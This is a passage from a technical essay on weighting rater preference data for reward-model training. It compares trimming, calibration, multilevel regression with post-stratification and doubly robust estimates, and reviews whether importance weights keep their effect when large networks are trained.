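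Shrinking the weights is easier to justify when the inclusion probabilities are uncertain, because the largest weights are the most sensitive to small errors. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias that results from dividing by an estimated probability $\hat p_i$ when the true one is $p_i$. The paper is about recommender systems, where popular items are more likely to be seen and clicked. Applied to raters, its formula means that each person's loss counts $p_i/\hat p_i$ times on average instead of once. Suppose the developer puts both of the town's recruitment rates a tenth of a percentage point too low. Group A residents, at 1.5% instead of 1.6%, then count 1.07 times each, while group B residents, at 0.3% instead of 0.4%, count 1.33 times.

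Zhu and colleagues respond by blending each estimated probability with a second estimate. If a developer uses the average probability $\bar p$ as the second estimate and gives it a share $\alpha$ of the blend, the weight becomes

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{\bar p}{(1-\alpha)\hat p_i+\alpha\bar p}=\frac{w_i}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha w_i}$$

Kimura and Hino list this expression as the "relative" importance weight that Yamada and colleagues proposed in 2013. The weight cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, however rare a rater's group is. With $\alpha=0.2$, the limit is 5. In the town, the effective size then rises to 77 and the estimated share to 49%.

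### Merging groups and bounding the weights

Unlike capping and shrinking, merging can make use of similarities between groups. If the developer merges the two education levels within each group, all A raters again have a weight of 0.625 and all B raters 2.5, and the effective size rises from 55 back to 64. Merging adds no bias if graduates and non-graduates within a group have the same preferences. But if all four B raters who chose response 1 have degrees, the estimate moves from 43% to 45%, a bias of 2 points.

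*Comment* (2007), a reply to Gelman's article, observes that when statistical agencies decide which groups to merge, they implicitly rank their traits, because the sample will no longer match the population on the distinctions they drop. For preference data, the trait to keep is the one that best predicts which responses people choose.

Smoothing is a softer form of merging that uses a statistical model of the answers to set how far each group's weight is pulled towards the others. A multilevel model pools small groups in much the same way, which can give it a lower variance than raking. The right amount of smoothing depends on the question. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) points out that smoothed weights are specific to each survey outcome, while trimmed weights are the same for all outcomes. A preference dataset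 can have a different outcome for every prompt, compared with perhaps a few dozen in a survey.

Calibration can limit the weights directly. The developer solves the same problem as in raking, but adds the condition

$$w_{\min}\le w_i\le w_{\max}\quad\text{for every rater } i$$

This avoids the bias of trimming in the matched totals, but sometimes no such weights exist. When the weights average 1, the B raters must average 2.5 to make up half of the town, so no limit below 2.5 can be met. A limit of 2.5 works even when education must match too. It gives A raters with degrees a weight of 0.25, A raters without degrees 1.75, and all B raters 2.5. The largest weight falls from 3.64 under raking to 2.5, but the effective size rises only from 52 to 53 because B raters are still scarce.

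The developer can gain more precision only by accepting small mismatches between the weighted pool and its targets, as Sana and colleagues do with their quotas. If group B made up 45% of the weighted pool instead of 50%, a tenth below its target, the effective size would rise from 64 to 72. The estimated share would rise to 47.5%, which still favours the right response.

With only two groups, each of these adjustments amounts to lowering the ratio of B's weight to A's. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with the pool held at 80% A.

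| Weights | Ratio, B to A | Effective size of 100 raters | Share for response 1 | Error, 100 raters | Error, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.0 | 64 | 45% | 5.2 | 16.3 |
| Calibrated to within a tenth | 3.3 | 72 | 47.5% | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| Blended, $\alpha=0.2$ | 2.8 | 77 | 49% | 6.4 | 15.7 |
| Capped at 1.5 | 2.4 | 84 | 51% | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Square root | 2.0 | 90 | 53% | 9.5 | 16.6 |
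| None | 1.0 | 100 | 60% | 15.7 | 20.6 |

With 100 raters, every adjustment makes the estimate worse. With 10, the best adjustment reduces an error of 16 points by about half a point. The effective sample size rises with each row down the table, so a developer who tried only to maximise it would end up using no weights.

### Error bounds for weighted training

A reward model is more complicated than a single share, but learning theory arrives at the same quantity. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, take a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, and ask how far its weighted loss on $n$ independent training examples can fall below its true loss $R$ in the target population. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

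$$R\le \hat R_w+\frac{2\,w_{\max}\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted training loss and the weights average 1. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, called the second moment, is the large-sample design effect, so $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$ is approximately $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. The largest weight appears only in the middle term, which shrinks faster as $n$ grows.

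For the town's 100 raters and a probability of 95%, the added terms are 0.05 and 0.31. Together they give a margin of 0.36, which is too wide to be a useful forecast on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on. To cover a whole set of candidate models, Cortes and colleagues add a term for the set's size or complexity, and the bound still depends on the second moment.

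*Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains why the largest weight is a poor guide to how much precision is lost. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.05 apart are almost identical, yet the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail. Examples from that tail are so rare that the second moment of the weights is only 1.0025, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter of one per cent.

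Weighting works poorly when the training data are much less spread out than the target. Cortes and colleagues show that for bell curves, the second moment of the weights is infinite unless the training data's standard deviation exceeds about 71% of the target's. In their test, a classifier trained with weights learned quickly when that ratio was 75%, but at 30% its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A pool of mostly middle-aged raters, weighted by exact age to match all adults, could have the same problem.

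Cortes and colleagues also extend the analysis to any substitute weights $u$. The bound then contains a bias term, $|\mathbb{E}[(w-u)L]|$, and a term that grows with the second moment of $u$, so a substitute can accept some bias to reduce the second term, as trimming does. They tried two substitutes in the easier test. The first grouped examples into bands by weight and gave each band its average weight, with the number of bands chosen by cross-validation. This made learning faster than the full weights did. The second, capping, had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. That reasoning supports keeping the B raters' weight of 2.5, since B raters really are scarce, but might well justify capping a weight of 30 based on one or two people.

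Averaging weights by size can distort the estimate when it mixes groups. In the pool weighted by group and education, the 40 largest post-stratification weights belong to all 20 B raters and to the 20 A raters without degrees. Giving each of them the average weight of 2 raises the effective size from 55 to 60, but it gives group A 60% of the total weight and moves the estimate from 45% to 50%.

These bounds fit preference training only loosely. The preference loss has no upper limit. Comparisons by the same person also aren't independent, so $n$ should be the number of raters. The theory assumes the weights are known, and it applies to a finished model, so it doesn't cover the extra noise that uneven weights add to each gradient step.

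### Diagnostics to report

Developers should report the effective sample size, which is quick to calculate, next to the number of raters, with a separate figure for any subject that only some raters saw. The share of total weight held by the few most heavily weighted raters is also informative. In the LEXIMIN example, ten people hold 44% of the weight, even though an effective sample size of 43 sounds tolerable.

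If the developer trims the weights, the report should give the cap, the population totals before and after trimming, and the results at several other caps. If the preferred response changes with the cap, as it does in the town at a cap of 1.67, it depends on the developer's choice as well as the raters' answers. Little and Vartivarian suggest estimating the root-mean-square error of the weighted and unweighted results to see whether weighting is worthwhile. In their simulations, an estimator that combined the two on this basis did somewhat better than always weighting.

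To estimate standard errors, the developer can repeatedly resample raters, keeping each rater's comparisons together, and recalculate the weights each time. This accounts for both the clustering and the variation in the weights that Gelman warns about. Repeating it with a large reward model would take a lot of compute, but a small model, or a simple summary such as the share preferring shorter answers, would show roughly how much the results depend on who was in the pool.

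A developer can also use the effective size to decide whom to recruit next. If A and B each make up half the population and have $n_A$ and $n_B$ raters, the effective size is $4/(1/n_A+1/n_B)$. Adding 20 A raters to the town's pool would raise it from 64 to 67, while adding 20 B raters instead would raise it to 107.

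## Weighting the data or modelling the raters

Every correction so far changes how much each rater counts but does not change the reward model itself. A developer could instead count all raters equally, give the model their traits as inputs, and then average its predictions over the population. Statisticians have long disagreed about which approach is better when the goal is a fitted model, such as a reward model, instead of a single percentage.

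### Pseudo-likelihood and the census parameter

Without weights, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the choices the raters made. With weights, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i\,\log P_\theta(\text{choice of rater } i)$$

Statisticians call this a weighted pseudo-likelihood. Giving a B rater a weight of 2.5 counts each of their choices two and a half times, so the sum is no longer the log-probability of any real dataset. In *Rejoinder*, Gelman (2007) says he does not know what a weighted logistic regression likelihood "is supposed to represent". The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so the same doubt applies to reward models.

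The usual answer is that the weighted sum estimates another sum, the one a developer would get by collecting choices from everybody. Bell and Cohen, in a *Comment* on Gelman's 2007 article about survey weighting, discuss the "census" coefficient, meaning the result of fitting the chosen model to the whole population. For a reward model, the census parameter is

$$\theta_{\text{census}}=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{pop}}(\theta)$$

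With correct weights, the weighted loss equals $L_{\text{pop}}$ on average, so the weighted fit approaches the census fit as the pool grows. For the two replies in the town, the census fit is a reward gap of −0.20.

This target exists even if the model is wrong, but the gap of −0.20 describes neither group A, whose gap is 0.85, nor group B, whose gap is −1.39. Gelman makes a similar complaint about fitting a straight line to earnings and height when the relationship differs between men and women. He says the population's best line can be defined, but it isn't clear why anyone should be interested in it. A developer who needs one score per response has a better reason to care, because the census fit is the best single set of scores under the chosen loss.

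### When weights change the fit

In a large pool, weighting changes the fit only if the model leaves out something related to who joined. According to Pfeffermann's *Comment*, the pool and the population follow the same model if, among people who face the same inputs, the chance of joining doesn't depend on the answer they would give. If the reward model is flexible enough to represent that model, the weighted and unweighted fits then approach the same limit.

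A standard reward model doesn't meet this condition, because its only inputs are the prompt and the responses. Of the 4,500 residents who prefer response 1, 60 joined the pool, or 1.3%. Of the 5,500 who prefer response 2, only 40 joined, or 0.7%. If the model also receives the rater's group, the difference disappears, since everyone in A had a 1.6% chance of joining and everyone in B had a 0.4% chance. Raters in the same group have the same weight, which cancels when the model fits that group. With or without weights, the model predicts that 70% of A and 20% of B prefer response 1.

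Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013) argue in *What Are We Weighting For?* that whether to weight also depends on the purpose. They regard weighting as uncontroversial for describing a population. In a survey that deliberately oversampled poor households, the estimated US poverty rate for 1967 was 26% without weights and 12% with them, and the official figure was 13%. For estimating causal effects, they distinguish three motives for weighting: to improve precision, to correct for sampling that depends on the outcome, and to account for effects that differ between people.

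Weighting intended to increase precision can reduce it. Studies of divorce laws weighted each US state by population, on the assumption that averages over more people are less noisy. In one set of regressions, this roughly doubled the standard errors of the estimated effects over a law's first eight years. People in the same state share influences that don't average out, however many residents the state has. Giving more weight to raters who make more comparisons has the same drawback, since one rater's comparisons are correlated.

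The reason to weight is stronger when sampling depends on the outcome. If researchers study how people commute by interviewing bus passengers at stations and drivers in car parks, a person's chance of being interviewed depends on the choice under study. Weighting by the inverse probability of selection corrects the fit. A reward model without rater traits has the same problem.

The remaining motive is to recover an average effect, and here weights often fail. Suppose that an extra 100 words makes no difference to group A but raises a response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in group B. The town's average effect is 5 points. Suppose also that B raters happened to compare pairs whose differences in length were twice as spread out, which makes the variance four times as large. A simple linear model with one slope for everyone gives each group influence in proportion to its weight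 times that variance. With correct population weights, the estimated effect is

$$10\times\frac{0.5\times4}{0.5\times4+0.5\times1}=8\text{ points}$$

Without weights, B's share is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the estimate is 5 points, which is right by accident. Weighting raters balances the people but not the comparisons they saw. Solon and colleagues advise researchers to study such differences directly instead of trying to average them out. They also recommend reporting weighted and unweighted fits together, since a large gap between them suggests that the model omits something or the researchers misunderstood the sampling.

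### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Gelman's article opens with "Survey weighting is a mess." His main complaint is that building weights involves arbitrary choices about which traits and combinations of traits to include, which groups to merge and where to cap the weights. He prefers multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which uses a model to estimate each group's answer and then averages the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population.

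Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, set out the two steps. For a yes-or-no question, the regression predicts the share $\theta_g$ of group $g$ that says yes:

$$\theta_g=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\sum_k \alpha^{k}_{g}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^k_g$ is an adjustment for the group's category on trait $k$, such as its age band. The adjustments for each trait come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the curve's width from the data. The second step is

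$$\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}=\sum_g \frac{M_g}{M}\,\hat\theta_g$$

The bell curve pulls the estimates for small groups towards the rest, an effect called partial pooling. In a simpler version that Gelman analyses, the estimate for a group with $n_g$ raters is

$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{(n_g/\sigma_y^2)\,\bar y_g+(1/\sigma_\theta^2)\,\hat\mu}{n_g/\sigma_y^2+1/\sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the group's observed share, $\hat\mu$ is the overall level across groups, $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance within groups and $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical spread between them. Take $\hat\mu=0.45$, $\sigma_y^2=0.2$ and a spread of 10 percentage points. If a group has two raters and both choose response 1, the estimate is 50%, not 100%. With 200 such raters it would be 95%, and with none it is 45%. MRP can therefore give an estimate for an empty group, which weighting cannot do, though that estimate comes entirely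 from other groups.

Gelman shows that this version of MRP is roughly the same as shrinking each post-stratification weight towards 1:

$$w_g^{\text{MRP}}\approx\lambda_g w_g+(1-\lambda_g),\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{n_g/\sigma_y^2}{n_g/\sigma_y^2+1/\sigma_\theta^2}$$

In the pool weighted by group and education, the ten B raters without degrees had a weight of 3. MRP would reduce that weight to about 1.7 on a question where groups typically differ by 10 points, and to about 2.5 where they typically differ by 25 points.

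The method has worked well for estimating opinion in each US state from national polls, with 64 demographic categories per state. But Gelman also reports a case where a weighted estimate seemed more believable to him than a regression estimate. Between 1999 and 2001, the share of New York adults in good or excellent health rose by 3.4 points according to weighted averages and by 6.6 points according to a regression that controlled for the weighting variables.

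MRP can also be biased if its model misses a pattern in the population. Gao and colleagues simulated surveys that underrepresented people over 60. They reduced the bias by pulling each age band's estimate towards that of the neighbouring band instead of towards the average of all ages.

### The 2007 debate

In one of five replies published with Gelman's article, Pfeffermann objected that MRP requires the analyst to know every variable that affects who is in the sample. When people decide whether to respond, even the survey's designers can only guess at those variables. MRP also needs population counts for every small group, and these may not exist. Pfeffermann also expected many analysts to weight a model they believed to be correct, in case it wasn't.

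Breidt and Opsomer's *Comment* defends weights as a division of labour. The people who collect the data know how they recruited respondents and can build that knowledge into a weight, which analysts can then use without seeing confidential details. A company that supplies raters could likewise attach a weight to each anonymous rater, so the developer would not have to learn anyone's religion or politics. The developer would need that information to train a trait-conditioned reward model.

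Little, whose *Comment* mostly supports Gelman, argued that the complaint about complicated models also applies to weighting. Post-stratification amounts to fitting a separate average for every group, with every possible interaction between traits, so it is the least stable model when groups are small. Little thought that merging groups or capping weights was the wrong remedy, because the population shares are known and need no adjustment, while the estimates for small groups need improving.

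Bell and Cohen's choice of method mattered less than their choice of variables. They analysed a survey that had too many men and was used to estimate the earnings gap between white and non-white people. The bias is roughly the excess share of men times the difference between the gap among men and the gap among women, and either weighting or modelling can remove it. The town's 15-point error has the same form. Correcting isn't worth the added variance if the groups barely differ, but it's rarely possible to tell this from the data. Bell and Cohen therefore recommend correcting unless there is strong prior evidence against it.

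Lohr's *Comment* warns anyone publishing MRP results that the equivalent weights change from question to question, so estimates that should add up may not, and some weights can be negative. A developer might struggle to explain why a religious rater counts for more on one prompt than on another. Lohr considered consistency and a transparent procedure essential for official statistics, though researchers studying relationships between variables might reasonably put the model first.

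In the rejoinder, Gelman conceded that the article had been too pessimistic and that both approaches can work reasonably well. Gelman considered weighting "a mess" but not a disaster, and thought regression was also a mess by that standard, though one Gelman felt comfortable with.

### A comparison on real surveys

Until recently it was hard to compare the two approaches on the same data, because the usual MRP models are nonlinear and have no exact set of weights. Giordano and colleagues get around this by calculating how much the final estimate would move if one person's answer changed slightly. That sensitivity serves as the person's weight, as long as the answers stay close to those observed.

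In the survey of married women's surnames, raking lowered the share who had kept their own name from 46% to 26%, while MRP put it at 29%. The standard errors were about 1.6 percentage points for MRP and 2.1 for raking (1.06 and 1.39 when expressed as standard deviations multiplied by the square root of the sample size). Raking's extreme weights probably explain its lower precision.

MRP balanced the sample less well than raking did. Its model had separate terms for education and decade of marriage but none for their combination. Its equivalent weights left a substantial mismatch for recently married women with more than a bachelor's degree, a group that the raking weights happened to balance. This mismatch could have biased the estimate, because 56% of these women had kept their names, compared with 41% of the others. But the model's average prediction error was close to zero for both groups,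 and adding the missing combination barely changed the estimate. An imbalance in the weights is therefore a reason to check a model, but doesn't prove that its estimate is biased. Because the true rate is unknown, the survey can't show whether 29% or 26% is closer to it.

MRP is sometimes less precise than raking. When Giordano and colleagues used national polls from 2004 to estimate support for same-sex marriage in California, MRP gave 46% and raking 35%, and MRP's standard deviation was nearly three times as large. The MRP model included each respondent's state, so it relied heavily on the Californians in the sample. The raking had no geographic variables and produced a precise estimate that was barely specific to California.

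### Reward models with rater traits

The equivalent for preference training is a reward model $r(x,y,a)$ that takes the rater's traits $a$ as an extra input. The developer trains it on the unweighted comparisons, predicts how each group would choose, and averages by population share:

$$\bar P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sum_g\frac{M_g}{M}\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,g)-r(x,y_2,g)\big)$$

In the town, this is half of 70% plus half of 20%, or 45%. The formula averages predicted votes, which can give a different result from averaging the rewards. The developer can then fit an ordinary reward model to the averaged shares to get a single score per response.

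*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) already uses this approach to rank language models, though not to train them. It gives each language model a baseline skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group, and post-stratifies the results to census figures. The adjustments are added together, so the statistical model could miss a preference specific to, say, young conservatives, much as the surname model missed a combination of traits. A reward model would also have to predict how each group will react to responses nobody has rated, whereas a leaderboard only compares a fixed list of competitors.

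Liu and colleagues describe several ways to put traits into a reward model. One lets them change only how reliably a person picks the better response, by multiplying the reward gap by a number that depends on the person. If that number is always positive, every group must favour the same response, so the model can't represent the town. A more flexible version by Lee and colleagues uses

$$r(x,y,v)=v^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

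where $v$ lists facts about the rater, $\phi$ is the language model's numerical summary of the prompt and response, and the table of coefficients $\Theta$ has low rank. Low rank means that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few common patterns, which lets small groups borrow information from large ones.

Raters' traits may still add very little to the model's predictions. *PEBS* (2026) examines how generously individual raters score responses. Of the traits tested, which included age, education and politics, only gender had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A rater's general generosity cancels out when they compare two responses, so this is weaker evidence about comparisons than about scores. But it fits the earlier finding that demographics usually predict individual ratings poorly. If training shrinks the predicted difference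 between groups towards zero, the averaged prediction moves back towards the pool's 60%.

### Doubly robust estimates

A developer can combine the two approaches by starting from the model's average prediction and using weights to correct its errors. With weights that average 1, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}}=\sum_g\frac{M_g}{M}\,\hat m_g+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{pool}}w_i\,(Y_i-\hat m_{g(i)})$$

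where $\hat m_g$ is the predicted share for group $g$ and $g(i)$ is rater $i$'s group. Statisticians call it doubly robust because in large samples it is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero in every group and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second term removes whatever error the predictions have left. The table shows this for the town, where the true share is 45%.

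| Predictions for A and B | Weights for A and B | Average prediction | Correction, points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% (no group difference) | 0.625, 2.5 (correct) | 60% | −15 | 45% |
| 70%, 20% (correct) | 1, 1 (no weighting) | 45% | 0 | 45% |
| 65%, 40% (halfway) | 0.81, 1.75 (halfway) | 52.5% | −3.75 | 48.75% |
| 60%, 60% (no group difference) | 1, 1 (no weighting) | 60% | 0 | 60% |

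In the third row, the predictions alone or the weights alone would leave an error of 7.5 points. Together they leave half that, because the error depends on the product of the two mistakes. The method gives no protection if the B raters who join are unusually secular for their group, because the predictions and the weights would then both rely on the same unrepresentative people.

Researchers mainly use these estimates to evaluate AI systems. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model rates every item, people rate only some, and the weighted differences between the two sets of ratings correct the model's errors. Because the researchers choose which items people rate, they can know each item's probability of selection exactly. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) more directly addresses the problem of a skewed rater pool. It has a language model imitate people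 with given traits, treats its ratings as an imperfect substitute for human ones, and corrects for both selection bias and a changed mix of cases. DRPO, Liu and colleagues' training method, is doubly robust in a different sense. It tolerates errors in either the preference model or the reference model, but does not correct for who became a rater.

For training, a developer could replace each label with a corrected one. If rater $i$ makes comparison $j$, the new label is the population's predicted share for that pair plus $w_i$ times the difference between the rater's actual label and the label predicted for that rater. If the predictions are correct, a B rater who chose response 1 would get the label 0.45 + 2.5(1 − 0.20), or 2.45. These labels average out to the right share over many raters, but the loss on a single label above 1 has no minimum. A large network that saw the pair only once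 could keep lowering the loss by widening the reward gap. It would be safer to estimate shares for groups of similar comparisons first and train on those.

### Choosing a method

Weighting is a better starting point than modelling the raters when the developer has one target population, a few groups with enough raters in each, and a reward model that must not take personal traits as input. It requires only one weight per rater and, with raking, only the population totals for each trait, not for each combination of traits.

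Conditioning on traits is worth the extra work when groups are small or the developer expects to change the target. The developer could train one model and use it for both US adults and a product's users, changing only the population shares. Conditioning also helps when groups rated different prompts. In the length example, estimating A's effect and B's effect separately and averaging them gives the correct 5 points, whatever pairs each group saw. But the developer needs traits for every rater, joint population counts, and enough comparisons from each group to learn how its preferences vary with the text.

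A doubly robust estimate suits a developer who has both a usable trait model and plausible weights, particularly for measuring shares on a small set of questions. It is harder to justify when each comparison comes from a single rater and some weights are large.

Weights can also help check a trait-conditioned model. Suppose the model includes group but not education, and the four B raters who chose response 1 all have degrees. Without weights, the model predicts that 20% of group B and 45% of the town would choose response 1. With the post-stratification weights for group and education, it predicts 16% and 43%. The weights would have made no difference if the model had included education and its interaction with group, so the change is a sign that the model is missing a trait.

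## What happens to the weights when a large network is trained

With correct weights, the weighted loss has its minimum in roughly the right place. But developers train a network by taking a limited number of noisy steps, each based on a handful of comparisons, rather than by solving for that minimum directly. A network with billions of parameters can also often fit every label it sees. Either of these can weaken or cancel the effect of the weights.

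### Weights that fade

The worry that weights lose their effect during training goes back to Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes in the loss across 17 ratios, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. The effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), and for most weightings the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one.

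Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine training runs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 votes agreed. Among runs with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because majority votes smooth out differences between runs, but the weights clearly mattered little by then.

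The same thing happened when BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences mean the same. The networks trained with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so the weights would still have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Discarding some of the images of one class made the network predict that class clearly less often, and extra weight on the remaining images didn't compensate.

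Byrd and Lipton ran the most relevant test for preference data when they flipped 5% of the training labels. Disagreement between raters has much the same effect as flipped labels if the network has no input for the rater. The flipped labels made the classes overlap, so the weights should have mattered, but the network could memorise those labels too, and the weights again had little effect.

### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to weight

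The weights determine how far a model leans towards an A rater or a B rater when it can't satisfy both. If the model can satisfy both, it doesn't need to compromise, so there is no trade-off for the weights to settle.

Let $d$ be the lead that the reward model gives to the response a rater chose. For large $d$, the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ is close to $e^{-d}$, so a comparison with weight $w$ contributes

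$$w\,e^{-d}=e^{-(d-\log w)}$$

Multiplying a comparison's weight by 4 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log 4$, or 1.39 points, from its lead. That matters when leads are around one point but hardly at all when they are around 20.

In the extreme case, the network is so flexible that it can set the lead for each comparison separately. Gradient descent with very small steps then raises each lead at the rate $w/(1+e^{d})$. With the town's weights of 0.625 and 2.5, and with training time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the leads grow as follows:

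| Training time | Lead on A's comparisons | Lead on B's comparisons | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | near 0 | near 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 5.50 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 8.74 | 10.13 | 1.16 |

The difference between the two leads approaches 1.39 and stays there while both continue to grow.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary separates the labels perfectly, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples, and the weights change only how quickly it gets there. Convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

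The widest-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are. So after very long training on single-rater comparisons, the network would no longer reflect the town's 45%, and it might not reflect the pool's 60% either.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so the weights can change the path training takes but not the parameters it ends at. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks.

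They also show that a small L2 penalty doesn't help. If a wide network with the penalty still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted network by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In a test on six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted models reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different parameters but no longer fitted the labels.

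Another option is a loss with a heavier tail. If the loss fell as $1/d$ instead of $e^{-d}$, a comparison with four times the weight would need twice the lead to exert the same pull, and that ratio would stay the same as the leads grew. Zhai and colleagues report that losses of this type make the final linear classifier depend on the weights. Such losses suit a developer who wants wider margins for a rare group, but they are less suitable for a reward model, whose scores are supposed to translate into the share of people who prefer each response.

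### Why stopping early preserves the effect

These proofs describe training that goes on indefinitely. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) study its earlier stages. They replace the network with a simpler model that can set each example's features freely, and use squared loss so that they can solve for the whole course of training.

In this model, training picks up distinctions between classes one at a time, strongest first. If each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare one, the distinctions among common classes are $\sqrt R$ times as strong and emerge $\sqrt R$ times as early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis measure the delay between the first and last distinctions as a fraction of the time taken to learn the first:

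$$\text{unweighted: }\sqrt R-1,\qquad \text{weighted: }\frac{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1}-1$$

For $R=10$, weighting reduces the delay from 2.16 to 0.13, and for any $R$ the weighted delay stays below 0.41. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same point. If training stops partway, therefore, the unweighted model has learned only the common distinctions, while the weighted model has learned nearly all the distinctions.

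A real network behaved similarly on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

Equal learning speed is a different goal from a representative average, and it can require different weights. The weights in the proof are proportional to one over the *square root* of each class's frequency. By the same formula, full inverse-frequency weights would make the network learn the rare distinctions $\sqrt R$ times sooner than the common ones. However, the digit experiment used full weights with a standard classification loss, and progress was still fairly even. So the weights still have an effect when training stops early, but there is no proof that the effect has exactly the intended strength.

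### One rater per pair or several

None of these experiments used preference data, but according to the theory, whether a preference dataset is at risk depends heavily on how many raters judge the same pair.

In the town example, all 100 raters compare the same two replies. The reward model assigns a single gap to that pair, so it cannot match every rater when they disagree. The weighted loss has a finite minimum at a gap of −0.20, and a network of any size that trains for long enough will reach it. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear models, which is that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

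Suppose that each of the 100 raters sees a different message from a grieving user, with a secular and a religious reply. A small model that learns only how much people like religious replies in general still has to compromise between the raters, and the weights still bring its prediction to 45%. A large network can memorise which reply won each of the 100 comparisons. It then no longer has to trade one rater's choice off against another's, so there is no compromise for the weights to change, and its scores for a new message depend on how it generalises from the memorised comparisons.

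Many preference datasets are closer to the second case. In PRISM, for instance, raters score responses within their own conversations, so a typical pair has one rater. Using DPO doesn't help, because its loss has the same shape. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model's log-probabilities must move to produce a given lead, but it doesn't limit the lead.

Collecting a second label for each pair helps only partly. If 60% of the pool prefers response 1, two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, the pair involves no trade-off between labels. With five raters per pair, only about 9% of pairs would be unanimous, but a developer with a fixed budget would cover a fifth as many pairs. It therefore makes more sense to collect several labels on a small set of prompts and use them mainly as a check.

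The developer can also prevent a perfect fit by training fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, examine networks in which only the last layer is retrained. The important quantity is $\delta$, the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of examples. When $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, the layer often can't fit every label, and weights continue to work. But they need to be larger than the population ratio. For two classes with shares $\pi_-$ and $\pi_+$, where $\pi_+$ is the smaller, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates under squared loss is

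$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

With an 80:20 split and very many examples, the weight that equalises the errors is 4. With five examples per input ($\delta=0.2$), it is 7, and when $\delta$ is 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises them.

Stromberg and colleagues balance error rates between classes, but the town needs an average over people, so a rater weight of 7 would not be correct for it. Their result still suggests that weights gradually become less effective as the number of parameters grows relative to the amount of data, well before the network can fit all the data. Applying the same treatment to a reward model with 4,000 inputs to its last layer and 57,750 comparisons gives a $\delta$ of about 0.07, so the weights would probably remain largely effective if only that layer were retrained.

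### Weighting, resampling and copying

A developer can draw B's comparisons more often and weight every drawn comparison equally, instead of multiplying B's losses by 2.5 and A's by 0.625. The expected gradient is the same, but the noise differs.

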